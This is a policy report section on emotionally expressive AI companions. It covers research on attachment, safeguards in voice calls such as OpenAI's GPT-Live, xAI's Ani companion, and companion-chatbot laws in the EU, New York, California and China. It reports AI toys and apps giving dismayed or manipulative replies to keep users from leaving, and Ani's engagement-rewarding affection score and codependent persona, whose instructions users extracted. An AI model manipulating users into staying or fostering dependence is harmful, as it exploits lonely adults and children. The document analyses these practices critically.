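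When the American consumer group PIRG tested several talking toys with language models in 2025, some gave dismayed replies when testers said they had to leave. These replies resemble the goodbye tactics in companion apps, but a six-year-old is much less likely than an adult to suspect a commercial reason for them. The testers were adults and tried only a few products, so the results can't show how often such replies occur or whether they keep children playing. To test the effect on children, researchers would need to compare a toy that gives dismayed replies with one that says goodbye cheerfully, ideally with a parent present and a short limit on the session.

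Isolated adults usually know that a companion is a machine, but they may have fewer people around them who would notice if it began to control them. Lonelier people also tend to use companions more, so they may encounter manipulative tactics more often. The experiments on farewells and charity used general samples of adults and did not report separate results for isolated people. Williams and Carroll's finding about the vulnerable 2% suggests that this omission is serious, because a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few users.

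### The case for expressive design

For some people, an expressive voice restores an ability they have lost. In 2025, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with ALS, a disease that had left his speech very hard to understand. Electrodes in his brain picked up signals as he tried to speak, and AI software turned them into sound almost immediately. He could stress a word, raise his pitch to ask a question and sing simple tunes. Listeners understood nearly 60% of his words. The study involved only one person, but it shows how much expression flat speech leaves out. The objection that expressive voices are deceptive doesn't apply here, because the feeling in the voice is his own.

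An expressive voice isn't always more accessible. Many blind people who use screen readers choose plain synthetic voices because these stay clear at very high speeds. This is another argument for letting users choose the voice.

Expression can also help people understand and remember. Jacqueline Kory Westlund and colleagues (2017) had a robot read a picture book to 45 children with an average age of five, using either a lively or a flat voice but the same movements. Children who heard the lively voice concentrated better, and their retellings stayed closer to the robot's story. Of the 34 who retold the story again four to six weeks later, those who had heard the lively voice told longer versions. Children liked the two robots about equally, so the benefit did not depend on liking the lively one more. The study was small and exploratory, but it is a good example of emotional expression that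 helps listeners do what they are trying to do.

Support for lonely people is probably the most important defence of emotional companions and the hardest to test. In the survey of 1,006 student users of Replika, 30 said without being asked that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can verify what would have happened otherwise, and the survey had no comparison group. But if even a few of those accounts are accurate, banning emotional companions could lead to deaths.

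That argument supports companionship, and only indirectly expressive voices or faces. In the Auckland trial, the emotional voice left people feeling less supported. A companion can also offer emotional support without trying to keep users from leaving. Flourish does this, and it let the simulated users leave all 200 times.

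## Limits set by developers and lawmakers

A filter can check a text chatbot's reply before the user sees it, but a voice assistant may be halfway through a sentence before a problem appears, so OpenAI gave GPT-Live safeguards that act during the call. Lawmakers have mostly relied on required notices every two or three hours and, more recently, on bans on AI systems showing emotion to children.

### Safeguards inside a voice call

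During a conversation with GPT-Live, software checks what the user and the model say. According to OpenAI, if the software finds something potentially unsafe, it can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the voice conversation. A user who talks about self-harm may be offered a crisis helpline.

These checks look for danger in a particular stretch of conversation. That is reasonable for self-harm, which a single sentence can reveal, but dependence tends to build gradually, so a filter may find nothing to flag in a single call. The monitoring of emotional reliance that OpenAI announced at launch is better suited to dependence, but the company didn't specify what results would concern it or what it would change in response.

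Ending a call is also risky. OpenAI reserves it for the most serious cases, which will often involve distressed callers, who could take it as rejection.

ChatGPT's voices are predefined, and safeguards stop GPT-Live from imitating a real person. These limits make fraud harder and remove one likely source of attachment. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* reports that some users in China had spent years training AI characters to speak in the voice of someone who had died. Developers can still make a predefined voice as warm as they like.

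Parents can decide whether their teenager may use ChatGPT's voice feature. This control makes most sense if voice is riskier than text. The month-long ChatGPT trial did not find that it was, although its participants were adults. Parents with linked accounts may also receive an alert about signs of self-harm, but OpenAI mentions no such alert for growing attachment.

### A companion sold as a girlfriend

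OpenAI treats attachment as a risk to test for, while xAI made it a selling point when it launched its animated companions in July 2025. Users could raise an affection score by talking to Ani, the anime girlfriend, and a high enough score unlocked more revealing clothes. The app's instructions to the model, which users extracted, described it as extremely jealous and in a "codependent relationship" with the user.

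The best defence of such a product is that adults who subscribe to a jealous girlfriend character have consented to it, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet has not asked for a confidant. That defence is weaker for the affection score, which rewards people for talking whether or not they enjoy the story.

Ani may not be the most effective design for creating attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with a moderately warm model and was lower with the warmest one, so more people might become attached to a restrained assistant than to one that acts infatuated. But Ani's subscribers chose her, and they may respond quite differently from a general sample of British adults.

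### What the laws require

The table shows the main rules on emotional expression, disclosure and dependence as of December 2026.

| Law | In effect | Users covered | Notice that it is an AI | Limits on emotion or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans from 2 February 2025, disclosure from 2 August 2026 | Everyone | Yes, unless obvious | No harmful manipulation, no emotion recognition at work or school |
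| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Everyone | At the start, then every three hours | None |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Everyone, with more for known minors | If users would be misled; every three hours for known minors | None |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with more for minors | Yes, with a reminder of time spent every two hours | No inducing dependence, no obstructing exit |
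| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Minors | No deceiving minors about what it is | No suggesting human emotions or a relationship |

New York's first law mainly targets personalisation. The New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A text-only program that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it could therefore qualify, but an animated companion with an expressive voice and no memory would not. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice, "either verbally or in writing", that the user is not communicating with a human, and apparently allows a companion to give that notice in its usual tender voice.

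California's definition gives more weight to humanlike presentation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", and can sustain a relationship. It exempts a smart speaker only if the speaker neither sustains a relationship nor produces output "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A speaker given a more expressive voice could therefore lose its exemption even if its abilities stayed the same.

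For adults, California requires the notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe" that the chatbot is human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. Most users of companion apps know what they are talking to, so a realistic voice on a telephone line seems more likely to meet it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, Californians can sue under SB 243, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's law.

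An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement", according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That wording might have covered an affection score or a teasing remark when a user says goodbye. The enacted law has no such rule. It does require annual reports from July 2027, but these will count referrals to crisis services and won't show how many users have become dependent.

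Both states returned to the subject in autumn 2026, again focusing on minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a new Californian law that limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires independent audits, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse).

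The New York Legislature's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which becomes Article 48, lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. It covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation by "writing or sound". With minors, the chatbot may not suggest that it "experiences human emotions", imply a personal relationship, flatter the user or make emotional appeals. It also may not use personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

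Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot she has lost her place on the team, and it answers, "I'm sorry, that's hard news to get." This is ordinary politeness, but it might also suggest a human emotion, especially if the voice drops on "sorry".

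The evidence supports the limits on emotion better than the limit on memory. In Kirk's trial, a warm manner did far more than memory to make an AI feel like a friend, although the participants were adults. The memory rule could also stop an AI tutor from recalling that a pupil panics about fractions. However, lawmakers may want the rule to protect privacy as well as limit attachment.

Article 48 will also affect adults, because a company must check that a New Yorker isn't a minor before offering them the listed features. The company can't rely only on the user's own claim to be an adult.

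### Dependence as a target in China and Europe

China's rules apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates one of the prohibited acts as "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction". Companies also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service or offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

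The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks it to by voice, keyword or button, and bars it from using further conversation to get in the way. This rule has the most direct experimental support of the provisions discussed here. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave.

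The ban on inducing dependence will be harder to enforce. Just Security notes that emotional dependence isn't a separate item in the safety assessment companies must file, so regulators may have to infer it from figures such as hours of use. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can also order a service to close.

ByteDance and Alibaba closed the user-made characters on their main assistants around the day the rules took effect, although the rules did not require companies to remove adults' companions. Closing the characters was probably simpler than working out which ones complied. Smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around chatting with characters. The rules against dependence thus caused widespread distress among users who lost their companions, and may have moved some of the most attached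 to products that are harder to supervise.

The EU's AI Act doesn't single out companions, but it prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone on an app for an extra minute and a half would hardly qualify, though manipulating a lonely user into giving up their savings might. The rule is narrower than China's but potentially far more expensive to break, because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

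The Act also bans software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, those who use such software must tell the people exposed to it. Both rules apply to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A classroom robot that labelled a pupil "sad" from her voice would probably break the ban, while one that guessed the same from her typed words would not. It is less clear how the rules apply to a speech-to-speech model that responds to a sigh without producing a label.

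### Reminding users that it is an AI

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, explained the reasoning for these notices in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. In his view, people know that a companion is an AI but begin to treat it as human, and a reminder "interrupts that process". This assumes that users' attachment depends on forgetting that the companion is an AI.

Much of the evidence suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI may do little to prevent attachment. Users of the Soulmate app knew that their companions weren't people and grieved anyway. Fan and Liu found that listeners trusted a voice more and felt more empathy for it when they thought it was human, but they were comparing people with different beliefs. A notice doesn't change the beliefs of users who already know they are talking to an AI, so it may work better at the start of a call from an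 unfamiliar realistic voice than in the second year of a relationship.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could even do harm. Some people may confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip, so a reminder gives them no reason to stop. If they are lonely and attached, it may also hurt them to be reminded that the companion they rely on can never be with them. This argument draws on related research, and how often reminders upset people remains to be shown. A company could test this by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders among existing users, then measuring distress that evening and dependence some months later. "You are talking to a machine" might have quite a different effect from "I'm an AI, and I'm glad you told me. Could you tell your sister too?"

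### Limiting time

Most users will not see a reminder that appears after three hours. Even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night, and cancels dinner with friends to do so, would never see it.

Experience with other technology suggests that gentle limits do little. TikTok introduced a prompt for teenagers that appeared after 60 minutes of use, but they could enter a passcode and continue. According to internal documents made public in 2024, the prompt reduced their average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

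Strict limits can fail as well. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had declined. Their data mixed adults with minors, so the study could have missed a change among minors. Just Security notes that Chinese minors can still get around age checks by registering with an adult's details.

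There is better evidence that stopping altogether can help some people, as the two-week break from AI did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. But a daily cap is a different treatment, and it could cut off someone in the middle of a crisis. It would need an exception for emergencies, which some users might learn to misuse.

### Reducing expressiveness for some users

Another option is to give vulnerable users a plainer companion. In Kirk's trial, the closest test of this idea, people with cold models felt less sad at parting, but their health was no better. A regulator who considers attachment harmful in itself could count that as a success, but one who cares about average well-being would see little benefit, at least after a month.

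These results concern wording. The revised ChatGPT trial found no significant effect of voice on dependence, so making the tone less expressive without changing the wording may do little to reduce dependence.

The timing of a reduction in warmth also matters. People in Kirk's trial had a cold model from the first day, while ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o's warmth overnight reacted with grief and anger. Starting new users with a moderately warm model is probably safer than making an established companion colder. Identifying which users need less warmth is also difficult, and anyone flagged by mistake would find a familiar voice turning distant for no apparent reason. Letting users turn down the warmth themselves avoids that mistake, but the most dependent users may be the least willing to do it.

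### Robots that learn, and companions that end

Personalised robots in the home raise the same questions. Andriella and colleagues divide such a robot's life cycle into six phases: design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and end of life. They trace risks through these phases, including manipulation and the erosion of autonomy.

Designers can choose how much control to leave with the user. Andriella and colleagues point out that changes are easier to understand when people adjust the robot's settings themselves, but that this puts those with little time or technical confidence at a disadvantage. Alternatively, the robot can learn by itself and ask the user to approve or correct it at key points. For example, if it infers that its owner is lonely on Sundays, it could ask whether she would like it to start conversations then, instead of just becoming more talkative. Asking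 protects her autonomy, but it slows the robot down, and her answers may change from week to week.

A failing company has little money or time, so it can easily neglect how it shuts a service down. China's rules require advance notice of a closure, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible, but they set no minimum notice period. They also give users the right to copy their chat histories. SB 243 and Article 47 include neither a notice requirement nor a right to copy chat histories.

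Notice and a copy may not be enough. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, who exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Many participants in Kirk's trial chose to say goodbye to their AI, so users like Li would probably welcome a final conversation. Whether it would ease their grief is unknown, because the researchers offered every participant the choice.

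A chat history also leaves out the model, the character's instructions and the voice. When Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, closed, it went further and released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from a computer at home. Families needed some technical skill and their own access to a commercial language model, so many children will still have lost their robot. A law could require companies to prepare such software, or set aside money for a few months of service, before they sell the first robot. Companies would also have to delete their copy of what the robot had learned about a family after the family had been able to save its own.
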